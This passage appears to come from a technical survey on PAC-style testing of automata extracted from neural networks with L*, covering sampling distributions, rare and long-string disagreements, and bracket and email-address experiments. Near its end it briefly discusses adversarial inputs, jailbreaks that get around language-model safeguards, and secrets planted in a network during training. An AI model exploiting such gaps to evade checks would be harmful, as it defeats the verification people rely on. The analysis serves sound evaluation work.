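Machine learning researchers usually measure a classifier's accuracy on held-out data, which are examples not used in its training. The last test of a run is statistically a held-out test, with the automaton A as the classifier and the network's outputs as the labels.

If the true error is p, m independent draws all agree with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/m, because ln 20 is about 3. So if m strings produce no disagreement, the error is at most about 3/m with 95% confidence. This is the shipment calculation of Chen and colleagues, solved for the defect rate instead of the number of items. The bound is 0.81% for 369 strings and 0.1% for 3,000.

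These bounds are tighter than the ones the full procedure gives. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the tenth test uses 993 strings, for which the 3/m rule gives a bound of 0.3%, but the bound for the run as a whole is only 1%. They differ because the rule applies to a single test whose result would have been reported either way, while L* keeps testing until a test finds no disagreements and reports only that one.

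A user who wants the tighter bound can draw one more sample after L* has finished. If the network and the automaton agree on 3,000 fresh strings, the error is at most about 0.1% with 95% confidence, no matter how many hypotheses came before. But the user has to report the result whatever it is, because returning to L* after a disagreement and then repeating the final test would bring back the problem of testing many hypotheses.

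The statistical part of the guarantee does not depend on L*. A hand-drawn automaton that passed the same held-out test would have the same bound. L* contributes a good candidate, built from strings chosen to reveal how the network behaves, and some evidence that does not rest on probability. If the network's answers are consistent, the counterexamples are certain, and any DFA for the network's language must have at least as many states as A. This evidence gives no upper limit on the number of states needed, as the one-state DFA in the example with ten b's shows.

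### Whether later hypotheses are better

Each new hypothesis of L* has more states than the one before and fits more of the network's answers, but it is not always closer to the network.

Suppose the network accepts only the string aa. The first hypothesis has one state and rejects everything, and the only possible counterexample is aa. L* then builds a DFA with three states that accepts after two a's in a row but returns to its start state whenever it reads a b, so it also accepts baa, abaa and infinitely many other strings. Any counterexample to this second hypothesis leads to the correct DFA, which has four states. The table shows the errors under two distributions that differ only in the probability of stopping at each step. If a string continues, the next symbol is equally likely to be a or b.

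| Hypothesis | States | Error if strings stop with probability 1/2 | Error if strings stop with probability 1/10 | Shortest counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3.1% | 2.0% | aa |
| Second | 3 | 1.6% | 10.2% | baa |
| Third | 4 | 0 | 0 | none |

The second hypothesis is an improvement on short strings, but on longer strings, which contain many more b's, it is five times worse than rejecting everything.

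The length of the shortest counterexample does not depend on a distribution, and by this measure the second hypothesis is better than the first. But Smetsers, Volpato and colleagues showed in *Bigger is Not Always Better* (2014) that this length can also decrease from one hypothesis of L* to the next. They modified L* so that the length never decreases, and their preliminary experiments suggest that the change also reduces the number of equivalence queries. Comparing two successive hypotheses takes little computation because both are DFAs, and running the network on a shortest string where they differ shows which one is correct on that string.

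van den Bos, Smetsers and Vaandrager (2016), in *Enhancing Automata Learning by Log-Based Metrics*, extended the result to Mealy machines, which produce an output for every input symbol, and to any measure of quality that assigns weights to input sequences. An added component, the Comparator, ensures that quality never decreases by the chosen measure. In preliminary experiments it also significantly reduced the number of inputs needed to learn a correct model.

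None of this weakens the guarantee for a passed test, because every hypothesis has to pass its own test. In the example with longer strings and ε = δ = 0.05, the first hypothesis is acceptable, but its test finds aa and rejects it in about 78% of runs. The worse hypothesis that follows has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing. If a user has to stop a run early, however, the last hypothesis may not be the best one. Mayr's 20 runs that produced six different DFAs all ended at the state limit, but the last hypothesis had the smallest error each time.

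## The probability distribution over strings

Angluin's test meets Valiant's criterion for every distribution D, which is why people call PAC guarantees "distribution-free". A user may choose any D, but the guarantee holds only for the D that produced the test strings. Fernando and colleagues regard this as a key limitation, since people who want to learn a language rarely have a particular distribution in mind.

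This table shows how much the choice of sampler matters when testing the two-state hypothesis for (ab)*, which wrongly accepts bb. The network has learned (ab)* perfectly, and only the sampler varies. "Valid" strings are those in (ab)*.

| Sampler | Error of the two-state hypothesis |
|---|---|
| All strings of up to 10 symbols, equally likely | 33.1% |
| Random length from 0 to 10, then random symbols | 25.3% |
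| Stop with probability 1/10 at each step | 25.4% |
| Stop with probability 1/2 at each step | 6.7% |
| Stop with probability 1/2, but half the sample valid and half invalid | 7.1% |
| Valid strings only | 0 |

With ε = 0.1, the hypothesis is acceptable under the last three samplers and unacceptable under the first three. The last row is the most troubling because the hypothesis accepts every string in (ab)*, so a sampler that draws only valid strings never finds a disagreement, whatever the values of ε and δ. L* would stop at the wrong automaton in every run, even though the guarantee would still hold.

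### Why nobody can sample all strings uniformly

Every distribution D favours some strings over others, so the user cannot avoid the choice by treating all strings alike. There are infinitely many strings. If they all had the same probability u, their probabilities would add up to infinity when u is greater than zero and to zero when u is zero, but they have to add up to 1.

A uniform distribution does exist on a finite set, such as all strings up to a maximum length, but most of the strings it samples are at or near that length. Of the 2,047 strings of up to ten symbols over {a, b}, 1,024 have ten symbols and only seven have two or fewer. With the 256-character alphabet that Fernando and colleagues use, about 99.6% of the strings up to any maximum length have exactly that length.

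Most samplers therefore treat length separately. *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues, 2019) studies systems that respond partly at random. It adds a distribution over run lengths, which is needed to define a probability for each finite run. Strings can be handled the same way, with D first giving each length a probability and then dividing it among the strings of that length. The distribution within each length can be uniform, but the distribution over lengths can't be unless the user sets a maximum, because there are infinitely many lengths too.

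### Common samplers

The simplest sampler picks a length uniformly at random from a fixed range and then picks each symbol uniformly at random. Over an alphabet of k symbols, a string of length n within the range has probability 1/(m · kⁿ), where m is the number of lengths in the range. With lengths from 0 to 10 over {a, b}, the empty string has probability 1/11 and each string of ten symbols has probability 1/11,264. Strings outside the range have probability zero.

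Fernando and colleagues used this sampler to learn arithmetic expressions, JSON, nested brackets and dates. They ran the learner 100 times on each language with ε = δ = 0.05, and every automaton it returned had a measured error within the tolerance. They also measured the F1 score, which is high only if most strings the automaton accepts are valid and it accepts most valid strings. In a second experiment, in which three of the four languages allowed deeper nesting, the F1 score was 0 for every combination of ε and δ they tried.

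These results are consistent with each other. About 36,500 of the 256⁸ eight-character strings are dates of the form DD/MM/YY, and the sampler spread its draws over lengths from 8 to 40, so a random string is a date with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. This is also the error of an automaton that rejects every string. On the same four languages, a sampler designed to build valid strings led to F1 scores close to 1 at its best settings.

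Another common sampler, used in the earlier examples, stops with the same probability p at each step. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) uses it to test RNNs. A string of length n has probability p(1 − p)ⁿ times the probabilities of its symbols. The average length is 1/p − 1 and the variance is (1 − p)/p². The average is therefore one symbol when p = 1/2 and nine when p = 1/10, with a standard deviation of about 9.5 in the second case. The sampler can produce every string as long as every symbol has a positive probability, although long strings become extremely rare.

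A sampler can also follow rules about which symbols may come next. In *Bridging the Gap*, Busi, Focardi and Luccio (2024) extract automata from Sancus, a security architecture that isolates trusted code on small processors, to find out whether an attacker can learn a secret. At each step, their sampler extends a sequence of actions with a certain probability, choosing at random among the actions allowed by their specification of the attacker and the trusted program. Their theorem requires the test to sample from the same distribution that the error bound uses. Sequences that the specification forbids have probability zero, so the test can't find an attack that needs a forbidden action. This restriction suits their question, which is about a specified attacker.

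### Training data and its generator

The network's training data is an obvious candidate for D because it resembles the inputs the network was built for. But if strings are drawn from a stored set of 10,000, only those strings have positive probability, so random sampling is unnecessary. Running the network and the automaton on all 10,000 gives the exact error under D, without ε or δ, but no information about any other string.

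Sampling strings outside the dataset requires the process that generated the data. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) describes such a process for regular languages. The process starts from a DFA for the language, with the states that can never lead to acceptance removed. In each state, all remaining transitions are equally likely, and in an accepting state, stopping is another equally likely option. The generator picks a random length from those in the chosen range for which the language has strings, then samples a string of that length according to the automaton's probabilities. At a minimum, every string of the language within the length range should have a non-zero probability.

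That procedure produces only valid strings. Training also requires invalid strings, and their proportion is another choice. Weiss and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of accepted and rejected strings at each length where this was possible. They checked their networks' accuracy on strings of lengths 1, 4, 7 and so on up to 28. If a user used only those lengths for D, every string of two or three symbols, including bb, would have probability zero.

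Such gaps can hide real errors. Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained seven networks to recognise contact sequences, chains of people who met one after another. The valid chains in the training data had lengths from 5 to 15, and the networks averaged 99% accuracy on test data made the same way. Yet each network accepted at least one sequence of two people with no recorded contact. A D that copied the training data would rarely or never draw a string that short.

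Marzouk notes that the data distribution is unknown in most applications, whereas in extraction experiments the researcher controls it. Researchers commonly draw training strings from all lengths up to at least twice the number of states in the target's minimal DFA, because two inequivalent DFAs with k states each must disagree on some string of length at most 2k − 1. This works for benchmarks with a known target, but a user testing an automaton against a trained network has no such bound, since the network's language may need many more states than the target language or may not be regular.

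### Strings drawn from a language model

Marzouk also objects to treating all strings as equally important. He gives the example of a DFA extracted from a network that classifies the sentiment of sentences, where agreement on "I am happy" matters much more than agreement on "Be to tree". He therefore adds a reference language model, alongside the network and the learner, that assigns a probability to every string. It can be a probabilistic automaton or another neural network. The sampler with a fixed stopping probability is the simple case of a language model with a single state.

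In Marzouk's framework, the learner may be able to draw a random string from the reference model, draw a random string together with its probability, or request the most probable string it has not yet seen. The last option allows testing without randomness. Suppose the model stops with probability 1/2 at each step over {a, b}. The most probable strings are the shortest ones, and the 127 strings of up to six symbols have a total probability of 99.2%. If the automaton and the network agree on all of them, the error is certain to be at most 0.8%. The random test at ε = 0.01 needs 369 strings and can still miss an error larger than ε.

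This advantage disappears quickly when the probability is spread more widely. If strings stop with probability 1/10 at each step, covering 99% of the probability means checking all strings of up to 43 symbols, about 17.6 trillion in total. The random test still needs 369 strings.

The framework also changes the criterion for accepting an automaton, because a network's language may not be regular. Marzouk's test accepts an automaton if its error is at most ε above the lowest error that DFAs can reach or approach under the reference model. If the language is regular, that lowest error is zero and the criterion is the same as Angluin's. Otherwise the test is harder to carry out, because random strings give a direct estimate of a given automaton's error but not of the lowest error.

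Marzouk proves a bound for a learner that only draws random strings, has the network label them, and picks a DFA by weighing its mistakes on the sample against its number of states. The proof assumes that the smallest DFA within ε of the best possible error has at most on the order of 1/ε states. The learner then needs at most on the order of (k log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε³ strings, where k is the alphabet size. Making ε ten times smaller multiplies this bound by at least a thousand, while a single one of Angluin's tests needs ten times as many strings. The bound covers only the number of queries, and finding the best DFA for the sample may take far too long.

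Marzouk points out that the assumption concerns the network and the reference model together. In the earlier example of a network that accepts strings with fewer than ten b's, strings stopped with probability 1/2 at each step, and a one-state DFA was almost always right. If they stop with probability 1/50 instead, about two thirds of them contain at least ten b's, and the better of the two one-state DFAs is wrong on a third of all strings. Under this second model, a DFA has to count b's to describe the same network well.

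### Moving a guarantee to another distribution

Often the strings that matter come from one distribution, P, while the test used another, D. A guarantee for D carries over to P if there is a number c such that

P(w) ≤ c · D(w) for every string w.

The error under P is the sum of P(w) over the disagreement set. Each term is at most c · D(w), so the sum is at most c times the error under D. If the error under D is at most ε, the error under P is at most cε. The failure probability δ stays the same, because the same runs succeed or fail.

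For example, suppose strings over {a, b} end with probability 1/10 at each step under the test distribution D, but with probability 1/2 under the distribution of interest P. For a string of length n, the ratio of P to D is 5 · (5/9)ⁿ. This is largest for the empty string, which has probability 1/2 under P and 1/10 under D, so c = 5. Passing the test at ε = 0.01 shows that the error under P is at most 5%. For a 1% bound, the user can run the test at ε = 0.002, which increases the number of strings in the first test from 369 to 1,845.

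It takes less work for the user to check very short strings directly, since the ratio is large only for those. If the network and the automaton agree on λ, a and b, every string they disagree on has at least two symbols, and the ratio for such strings is at most 1.54. These three extra queries lower the bound from 5% to 1.5%. Also checking the four strings of length two lowers it to 0.86%.

The rule does not work in the opposite direction. If the test strings stop with probability 1/2 and the strings of interest stop with probability 1/10, the ratio is (1/5) · (9/5)ⁿ. This ratio grows without limit as strings get longer, so no value of c works, even though both distributions give every string a positive probability.

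The imbalance is milder for a balanced sample. Suppose the network accepts 1% of the strings that users send, and the tester draws half the sample from those accepted strings and half from the rejected ones. This gives each accepted string 50 times its original probability and each rejected string slightly more than half its original probability. A guarantee under the balanced distribution carries over to the original one with c = 1.98, so the bound on the error at most doubles. In the other direction, c = 50. The automaton that rejects everything reaches this limit, with an error of 1% on the original strings and 50% on the balanced ones. The drawback of balancing is that the tester has to run the network on about 100 of the users' strings to find each accepted one.

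A user who cares about several distributions can test on a mixture of them. If D picks one of three distributions at random for each string, each of the three gives any string w a probability of at most 3 · D(w). Passing the test at ε = 0.01/3 therefore limits the error to at most 1% under all three. The first test takes 1,107 strings, about as many as three separate tests of 369.

If P includes strings that D never draws, no c exists, and the automaton and the network could disagree on all of those strings without the test detecting it. Suppose D draws lengths from 0 to 10 uniformly and P stops with probability 1/10. Strings of up to ten symbols are at most 1.1 times as likely under P as under D, so with ε = 0.01 they contribute at most 1.1% to the error. But 31.4% of the strings drawn from P are longer than ten symbols, so the best possible bound on the total error is 32.5%. A larger sample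 from D could reduce only the 1.1%.

### Inputs that the test never passes to the network

Even when D covers the inputs, a test can miss part of the network's behaviour if something other than the network supplies the answers. da Silva and Yovine found such a case in the extraction of grammars for nested structures.

No DFA can recognise balanced brackets of unlimited depth, because it would have to remember how many brackets are open. *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) gets around this by turning strings into trees. The empty string becomes a leaf, written □. An opening bracket becomes a node with two branches. The left branch holds whatever is inside the brackets. The right branch starts with the matching closing bracket, whose own single branch holds the rest of the string. With a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one, the string aabb becomes

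a(a(□, b(□)), b(□)).

To recover the string, one writes each node's symbol before those of its branches, from left to right, and skips the leaves. Each bracket sits directly above its partner in the tree, however far apart they are in the string. A finite tree automaton can therefore check that they match, because it works from the leaves to the root and gives each node a state based on its symbol and the states of its branches. A version of L* for trees learns such an automaton, and a further step converts it into a grammar.

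Many trees over the same symbols do not have the required shape. Some still give a well-formed string. For example, swapping the branches of the inner a in the example above produces a different tree for aabb. Others give an ill-formed string, such as aab, which results from replacing the root's right branch with a leaf and has an unmatched opening bracket. The 2021 method rejects every tree with the wrong shape without querying the network.

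This rule loses no information when a badly shaped tree gives a well-formed string, because the correctly shaped tree for that string already records the network's answer. For an ill-formed string, the rule is a guess, which is correct if the network rejects all such strings, as a perfect bracket checker would.

The 2021 method looked for counterexamples by random sampling and by searching the network's internal state. da Silva and Yovine replace this with Angluin's test on random trees, so the method works for any network that returns yes or no. The proof is the same as for strings, but the test compares the automaton with the answers that L* receives. Under the old rule, the network supplies these answers only for correctly shaped trees. Passing the test is therefore evidence that the automaton agrees with a filtered network, meaning a bracket checker followed by the original network. The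 filtered network is the right one to study if the deployed system has such a checker in front. If users can send any string directly to the network, the guarantee does not cover ill-formed input.

The filter can also weaken the evidence about well-formed strings. If a share s of the random trees has the correct shape, an overall error of ε allows an error of up to ε/s on those trees. With ε = 0.05 and s = 0.1, the automaton could be wrong on half of the correctly shaped trees.

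How trees are sampled is therefore important. da Silva and Yovine assume uniform sampling over all trees, which is impossible for the same reason as for strings. A limit on depth makes the set finite, and in their experiment on a trained transformer they set it to 5. But with one kind of bracket, and counting a single leaf as depth 0, only 22 of the about 1.1 billion trees of depth up to 5 have the correct shape. An automaton that rejects everything would therefore differ from the filtered network on at most 2 trees in 100 million. L* could still find the right grammar through its own queries, but a test with uniform sampling would add practically no evidence for it. A useful sampler has to favour correctly shaped trees, and the guarantee then depends on how strongly it does so.

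### A transformer trained on balanced brackets

To find out what the filter hides, da Silva and Yovine ran two versions of the learner. The first kept the old rule but also queried the network on each ill-formed string that came up, and recorded the output without passing it to L*. The second gave L* the network's actual output for ill-formed strings. They call each query on an ill-formed string a probe.

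They applied both to a bidirectional transformer that an earlier project had trained on balanced brackets. This kind of network uses the symbols on both sides of each position. They set ε = δ = 0.05 and the maximum depth to 5 because each query to the transformer was slow.

| | Filtered answers | Network's real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Membership queries | 136 | 13,594 |
| States of the tree automaton | 2 | 53 |
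| Probes with ill-formed strings | 78 | 12,001 |
| Probes the network accepted | 33 | 9,535 |

The filtered run returned exactly the two-rule grammar of balanced brackets. The second run's grammar had 259 rules, most of them duplicated or unreachable, but it agreed with the first on all well-formed strings in a random sample. However, the network accepted 9,535 of the 12,001 ill-formed probes in the second run, including 4,464 with too many closing brackets and 5,071 with too many opening ones. Someone who saw only the two-rule grammar would wrongly believe that the network checks whether brackets match.

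Da Silva and Yovine also tested an extreme, artificial target that accepts every string. With filtered answers, the learner still produced a small grammar for well-formed strings, even at the stricter settings ε = δ = 0.005. But on 15 targets that do reject all ill-formed strings, the learner produced the same results with and without the filter, and the targets accepted none of the 24,228 probes.

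The transformer accepted 79% of the ill-formed probes, but this does not show that it accepts 79% of all ill-formed strings. In the filtered run, the same network accepted 42%. The rates differ because the learner chose the probes. L* queries the strings it needs for its table, and these depend on earlier answers and counterexamples. In the second run, each accepted ill-formed string could add rows to the table and lead to more queries about similar strings. The 12,001 probes may also include repeats, because several trees can give the same ill-formed string.

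Da Silva and Yovine derive no PAC bound from the probes because such a bound requires a separate sampler, and the user would again have to choose a distribution. An estimate based on trees would give more weight to strings that many trees produce.

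## Why disagreements on rare strings go undetected

Once the user has chosen D, the chance of noticing a disagreement depends on two numbers, the sample size m and the probability p of the disagreement set under D. At least one of m independent draws hits the set with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

To make this at least 1 − δ, the tester needs about ln(1/δ)/p draws when p is small.

| Probability of the disagreement set | Chance that 369 draws hit it | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
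|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | almost 100% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 97.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 31% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.6% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.04% | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00004% | about 3 billion |

The middle column uses the first test at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Its sample is just large enough to reliably detect an error rate of 1%, and the probability of detection drops quickly at lower rates.

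A clean sample also gives very little information about how rare the remaining disagreements are. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that when the probability of an event is far below 1/n, a sample of n almost always contains no instance of it, whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. They used plain sampling to measure the probabilities of certain outputs of small language models, in the range from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. This took about 4.3 billion random inputs for each combination of model and input distribution, and an output with probability 10⁻⁹ would still be expected to appear only about four times.

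### A language with one secret string

The extreme case is the password language, in which the network accepts only one secret string of n bits. L* queries λ, 0 and 1, all of which the network rejects, and proposes the one-state automaton that rejects every string. The secret string is the only counterexample, so the random test finds the disagreement only if it samples that string.

Suppose D draws n-bit strings uniformly. The first test, with 369 strings, finds a 7-bit secret in 94% of runs, a 10-bit secret in 30% and a 20-bit secret in 0.035%. For a 40-bit secret the chance is about 1 in 3 billion, so the one-state automaton passes practically every time, although the correct DFA has 42 states. The guarantee still holds in all these cases because the one-state automaton's error is below 1% for secrets of 7 bits or more.

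Black-box tests can miss disagreements on rare strings even when they choose strings systematically instead of at random. In *A Note on the Number of Queries Needed to Identify Regular Languages* (1981), Angluin showed that membership queries alone cannot identify DFAs in polynomial time. She later described the proof as "an easy argument based on passwords" and noted that it holds even if the learner knows a bound on the number of states. With a randomly chosen n-bit password, each rejected string rules out only itself, so a learner that has tried q different strings has found the password with probability q/2ⁿ, however it chose them. Finding a 40-bit password with 95% confidence takes about 3.3 trillion uniform random draws, while trying every string in order takes at most 1.1 trillion, so a systematic black-box method reduces the number of queries by a factor of three at best. The same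 limit applies to the model-guided testing that Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues use in place of random strings in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*.

Membership queries help only after an equivalence test has found the secret string. L* then adds the string's 41 prefixes to its table and uses about 3,300 cells to learn which continuation completes each prefix. Finding that first counterexample takes almost all of the work.

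Few real systems are this hard to test. Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager report in *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning* that, in practical applications, input sequences of one or two symbols are often enough to tell every pair of a machine's states apart. In the password automaton, only the 40-symbol secret distinguishes the start state from the dead state. But their finding may not carry over to trained networks, because it is about machines that produce an output at every step, which reveals much more than a single yes or no at the end, and because nobody designed a trained network's internal states to be easy to tell apart.

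### The balanced-brackets experiment

Weiss and colleagues ran into the problem with networks trained on an ordinary language, the set of strings whose brackets balance. The alphabet had 28 symbols, the letters a to z and the two round brackets. Letters can appear anywhere, so a(a)ba and (()) both belong to the language. A DFA can recognize this language only up to a fixed nesting depth.

The two networks were an LSTM and a GRU (a similar but simpler type of RNN), each with two layers of 50 units. Each training set had almost 45,000 strings. The balanced strings had brackets nested up to 11 deep, and the unbalanced strings were made mostly by altering balanced ones. Each network classified its whole training set correctly.

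Weiss and colleagues then ran L* on each network twice, with a limit of 400 seconds per run. One run used the network's internal states to guide the search for counterexamples. The other drew up to 1,000 uniformly random words of each length, starting at length 1 and increasing until it found a disagreement. Both methods could also use the same two starting examples, the empty string and a single closing bracket.

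| | GRU, random | GRU, guided | LSTM, random | LSTM, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples found | 2 | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| Total search time for these | 33 s | 51 s | 291 s | 47 s |
| Greatest depth handled correctly | 2 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Agreement with the network on its training set | 87.12% | 99.98% | 94.19% | 99.98% |

Nearly every counterexample led L* to learn one more level of nesting. The guided search mostly returned strings of only brackets, such as (()) and then ((())), each within a few seconds. The random sampler took 32.6 seconds to find (()i)ma for the GRU and found nothing more. For the LSTM, it took 57.5 seconds to find tg(gu()uh) and another 231.5 seconds to find ((wviw(iac)r)mrsnqqb)iew, a 24-symbol word in which only the six brackets matter.

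The guided search also found a string with unbalanced brackets that the GRU wrongly accepts. The random sampler found no such string.

Weiss and colleagues' sampler tried progressively longer words until it found a counterexample or ran out of time. It was not a PAC test, because they set no ε or δ and the sampler had no rule for accepting an automaton. The experiment therefore compares two ways of searching for counterexamples and does not show that Angluin's guarantee fails.

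### Why random words rarely contain nested brackets

The result follows from counting. A random word of length L contains a particular sequence of 2k brackets, with letters everywhere else, with probability

C(L, 2k) · 26^(L − 2k) / 28^L,

where C(L, 2k) is the number of ways to place the brackets.

| Brackets in the word | Probability at length 10 | Probability at length 24 |
|---|---|---|
| | 3 × 10⁻² | 7 × 10⁻² |
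| (()) | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻³ |
| ((())) | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| (((()))) | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| ((((())))) | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

At length 10, balanced words with two levels of nesting are about 145 times rarer than those with one. Words with three levels are about 680 times rarer than those with two, and words with four are about 3,200 times rarer than those with three. An automaton that is correct up to depth two can disagree with a correct network only on balanced words with at least three levels. Almost all such words that sampling finds have ((())) as their only brackets.

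These figures are consistent with the sampler's results. With 1,000 words per length, the chance of drawing a balanced word of depth two or more is about 40% by length 10, and the two runs found such words at lengths 7 and 10. The chance of drawing one of depth three or more is only about 28% by length 24, where the LSTM run found one. For depth four it is about 0.2%. Running the sampler somewhat longer would not have brought it close to depth eight.

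An actual PAC test could have stopped even earlier. Suppose D draws words of length 10 uniformly, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. L*'s second hypothesis handles brackets correctly up to depth one and has an error of 0.022%. It passes its test of 439 words in about 91% of runs. This is the correct result, because its error is far below the 1% that ε allows.

Most of the difficulty comes from the 26 letters, which have no effect on whether a word belongs to the language. If the alphabet contained only the two brackets, ((())) would be one of just 64 words of length six, and 369 random words of that length would include it 99.7% of the time. Random sampling can work very well on languages with so few symbols. The extended version of Weiss and colleagues' paper, *Extracting Automata from RNNs using Queries and Counterexamples* (2022), reports that a random sampler with up to 1,000 strings per query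 recovered all seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages over two symbols. It took about ten seconds on each, whereas the guided method took less than one. Random sampling also succeeded on many of their randomly generated regular languages. Weiss and colleagues chose the bracket language to show where random sampling fails, so its poor result there is not typical of all networks.

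The same disagreement can be rare under one distribution and common under another. On random words of length 10, an automaton correct up to depth two has an error of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. The automaton the sampler extracted from the GRU disagrees with the network on 12.88% of the training strings, a rate about 400,000 times higher, so a sampler drawing from the training set would have refuted it after about eight strings on average.

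### Networks with perfect test scores

Weiss and colleagues also trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses over an alphabet of 38 symbols. A valid address had a name, an @ sign, a domain and an ending such as .com or .net. The network classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the guided search found that the network accepted 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, none of which contains an @ sign.

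The random sampler had 400 seconds for the same network and found no counterexample except 0@m.com, a valid address that Weiss and colleagues had supplied at the start. It found no others because valid addresses and wrongly accepted strings are both rare. At most about 2 in 10 million random strings of any given length are valid addresses. Even if the network wrongly accepted every combination of two letters or digits followed by .net, those strings would make up only about 4 in 10 million random strings of length six.

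Neither method produced a useful automaton. After 178 seconds, the guided run had produced a 134-state DFA that agreed with the network on the training set hardly more often than chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA describes what this network learned. But the guided run found the network's mistakes, which the test set and the random sampler had both missed.

The test set missed these disagreements because it contained only valid addresses and altered versions of them, generated the same way as the training data. A perfect score on 2,000 such strings is good evidence that the network classifies similar strings correctly, but weak evidence about other strings. Weiss and colleagues compare this with a network for reading out numbers that Gorman and Sproat built in 2016. It made no errors on 2.2 million validation examples but made a few on a separate blind test of 240,000.

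Stopping early would have been especially misleading in another experiment. The network had to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, possibly repeated, with lowercase letters scattered among them. It too scored 100% on its training and test sets. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the correct DFA for this language. The guided search took another 85 seconds to find that the network also accepts aca11, which has no 2, 3, 4 or 5. Strings made of three letters followed by 11 account for 0.06% of random five-symbol strings, and the network accepts only some of them. A test of 508 such random strings, the size of the third test at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, has only about a 27% chance of including a string of this shape. If the search had stopped before finding aca11, the user would have had a diagram of the intended language U and good reason to believe that the network had learned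 it.

### What "rare" can mean

A disagreement can be rare in three different ways, and the test measures only one of them.

A disagreement can be **rare under the sampling distribution D**, meaning that the sampler seldom produces a string from the disagreement set. The p in the detection formula is the probability that a single sample falls in this set.

A string can be **rare in use**, meaning that the network seldom receives it when people or other programs rely on the network. Nested brackets, for example, are rare in random strings but common in source code. If D is a good model of the inputs in use, a string's frequency under D matches its frequency in use, but there is no reason to expect this when the extraction samples strings uniformly at random.

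A disagreement can also be **rare in consequence**, meaning it seldom does serious harm. This depends on how often the disagreement occurs in use, how many strings the network handles, and what happens when the automaton is wrong about one. If a network classifies 10 million strings a day and its automaton is wrong about one in a million, they disagree about ten times a day, but the first test at ε = 0.01 would detect the problem in only 0.04% of runs. Ten misfiled log entries would hardly matter, but ten forbidden commands might do serious harm if they reached a machine because an engineer had checked the automaton and concluded that the network would block them.

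Language model researchers describe the same effect of scale. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, write that rare but severe failures can become significant at deployment scale, and that direct sampling is a highly inefficient way to estimate their probability. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) goes further and calls low-probability events "eventual certainties" under large-scale use. The detection formula also applies to a failure with probability p in deployment, with the number of test strings replaced by the number of uses, which for a popular system is far larger than any tester's sample.

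The error that ε limits weights each string by its probability, regardless of how much harm a mistake on it would cause. A user who knows which mistakes would be harmful can make D produce the relevant strings more often, for example by drawing half the sample from strings that contain a forbidden command. This helps only with dangers that the user has thought of.

### Whether the user has already accepted these errors

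One defence of the test is that the user chose ε, and the procedure promised only an automaton with an error below ε. A user who sets ε = 0.01 has accepted that the automaton may disagree with the network on one string in a million. If such errors matter, the user can lower ε. At ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.05, the first test needs about 3.7 million strings, which takes roughly an hour if the network classifies 1,000 strings per second.

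This defence holds for moderately rare disagreements, where an hour of computing is reasonable, but the test becomes less practical as the probabilities shrink. At ε = 10⁻⁹ it takes about six weeks, and the probability that a random word of length 10 consists of five nested pairs of brackets is still about 300,000 times smaller than this ε.

The more serious objection is that people can choose inputs on purpose. Someone who wants the network to accept a particular string will send that string rather than draw one from D, and will send it again if it works. Wu and Hilton give this as a reason to study rare outputs, since very rare inputs can become much more likely when the distribution shifts, especially if an adversary chooses the shift. Their example is "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a language model's safeguards.

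A guarantee transferred from one distribution to another can offer little protection. If someone always sends the string w, then w has probability 1 under the new distribution, and the smallest possible factor c is 1/D(w). The error bound becomes ε/D(w), which is below 1 only if D(w) is greater than ε. At ε = 0.01, at most 99 strings can have a probability that high. For any other string, the guarantee can hold even if the automaton is wrong every time that string is sent.

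An attacker still has to find such a string, and one who can only query the network has the same chance per query as the tester. A 40-bit secret is therefore as hard for that attacker to find as it is for L*. But many attackers know more. Whoever planted the secret during training already knows it. Someone with a copy of the network can search its internal states, as Weiss and colleagues did when they found 25.net in 1.6 seconds. Anyone who knows what the network is for can try likely strings, such as one with no @ sign or one with brackets nested three deep, and has a far better chance than a sampler that picks from all 28 or 38 symbols with equal probability.

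## Why disagreements on long strings go undetected

Whatever distribution D the user picks, very long strings have almost no total probability. The tester is therefore unlikely to draw them, and passing the test is hardly any evidence that the automaton and the network agree on them. Even someone who knows nothing about the network can send it a string longer than any the tester is likely to have drawn.

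### Every distribution has a tail

Let qₙ be the probability that D produces a string of exactly n symbols. These probabilities add up to 1, so there is a length L for which q₀ + q₁ + … + q_L is at least 1 − ε. All strings longer than L then have a combined probability of at most ε. If two languages agree on every string of up to L symbols, the probability of drawing a string on which they disagree is at most ε. They count as approximately equal even if they disagree on every longer string.

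A sampler that stops with probability 0.1 before each symbol produces a string of n or more symbols with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 1.08% for n = 43 and 0.97% for n = 44. At ε = 0.01, an automaton can therefore be wrong about every string of 44 or more symbols and still be acceptable.

An acceptable automaton does not always pass. A sample of 369 strings contains three or four of that length on average, so this automaton would fail the first test in 97% of runs. But errors that begin somewhat later usually escape:

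| Automaton is wrong from this length on | Error | Chance that 369 strings reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 1 in 103 | 97% |
| 66 | 1 in 1,000 | 30% |
| 88 | 1 in 11,000 | 3.4% |
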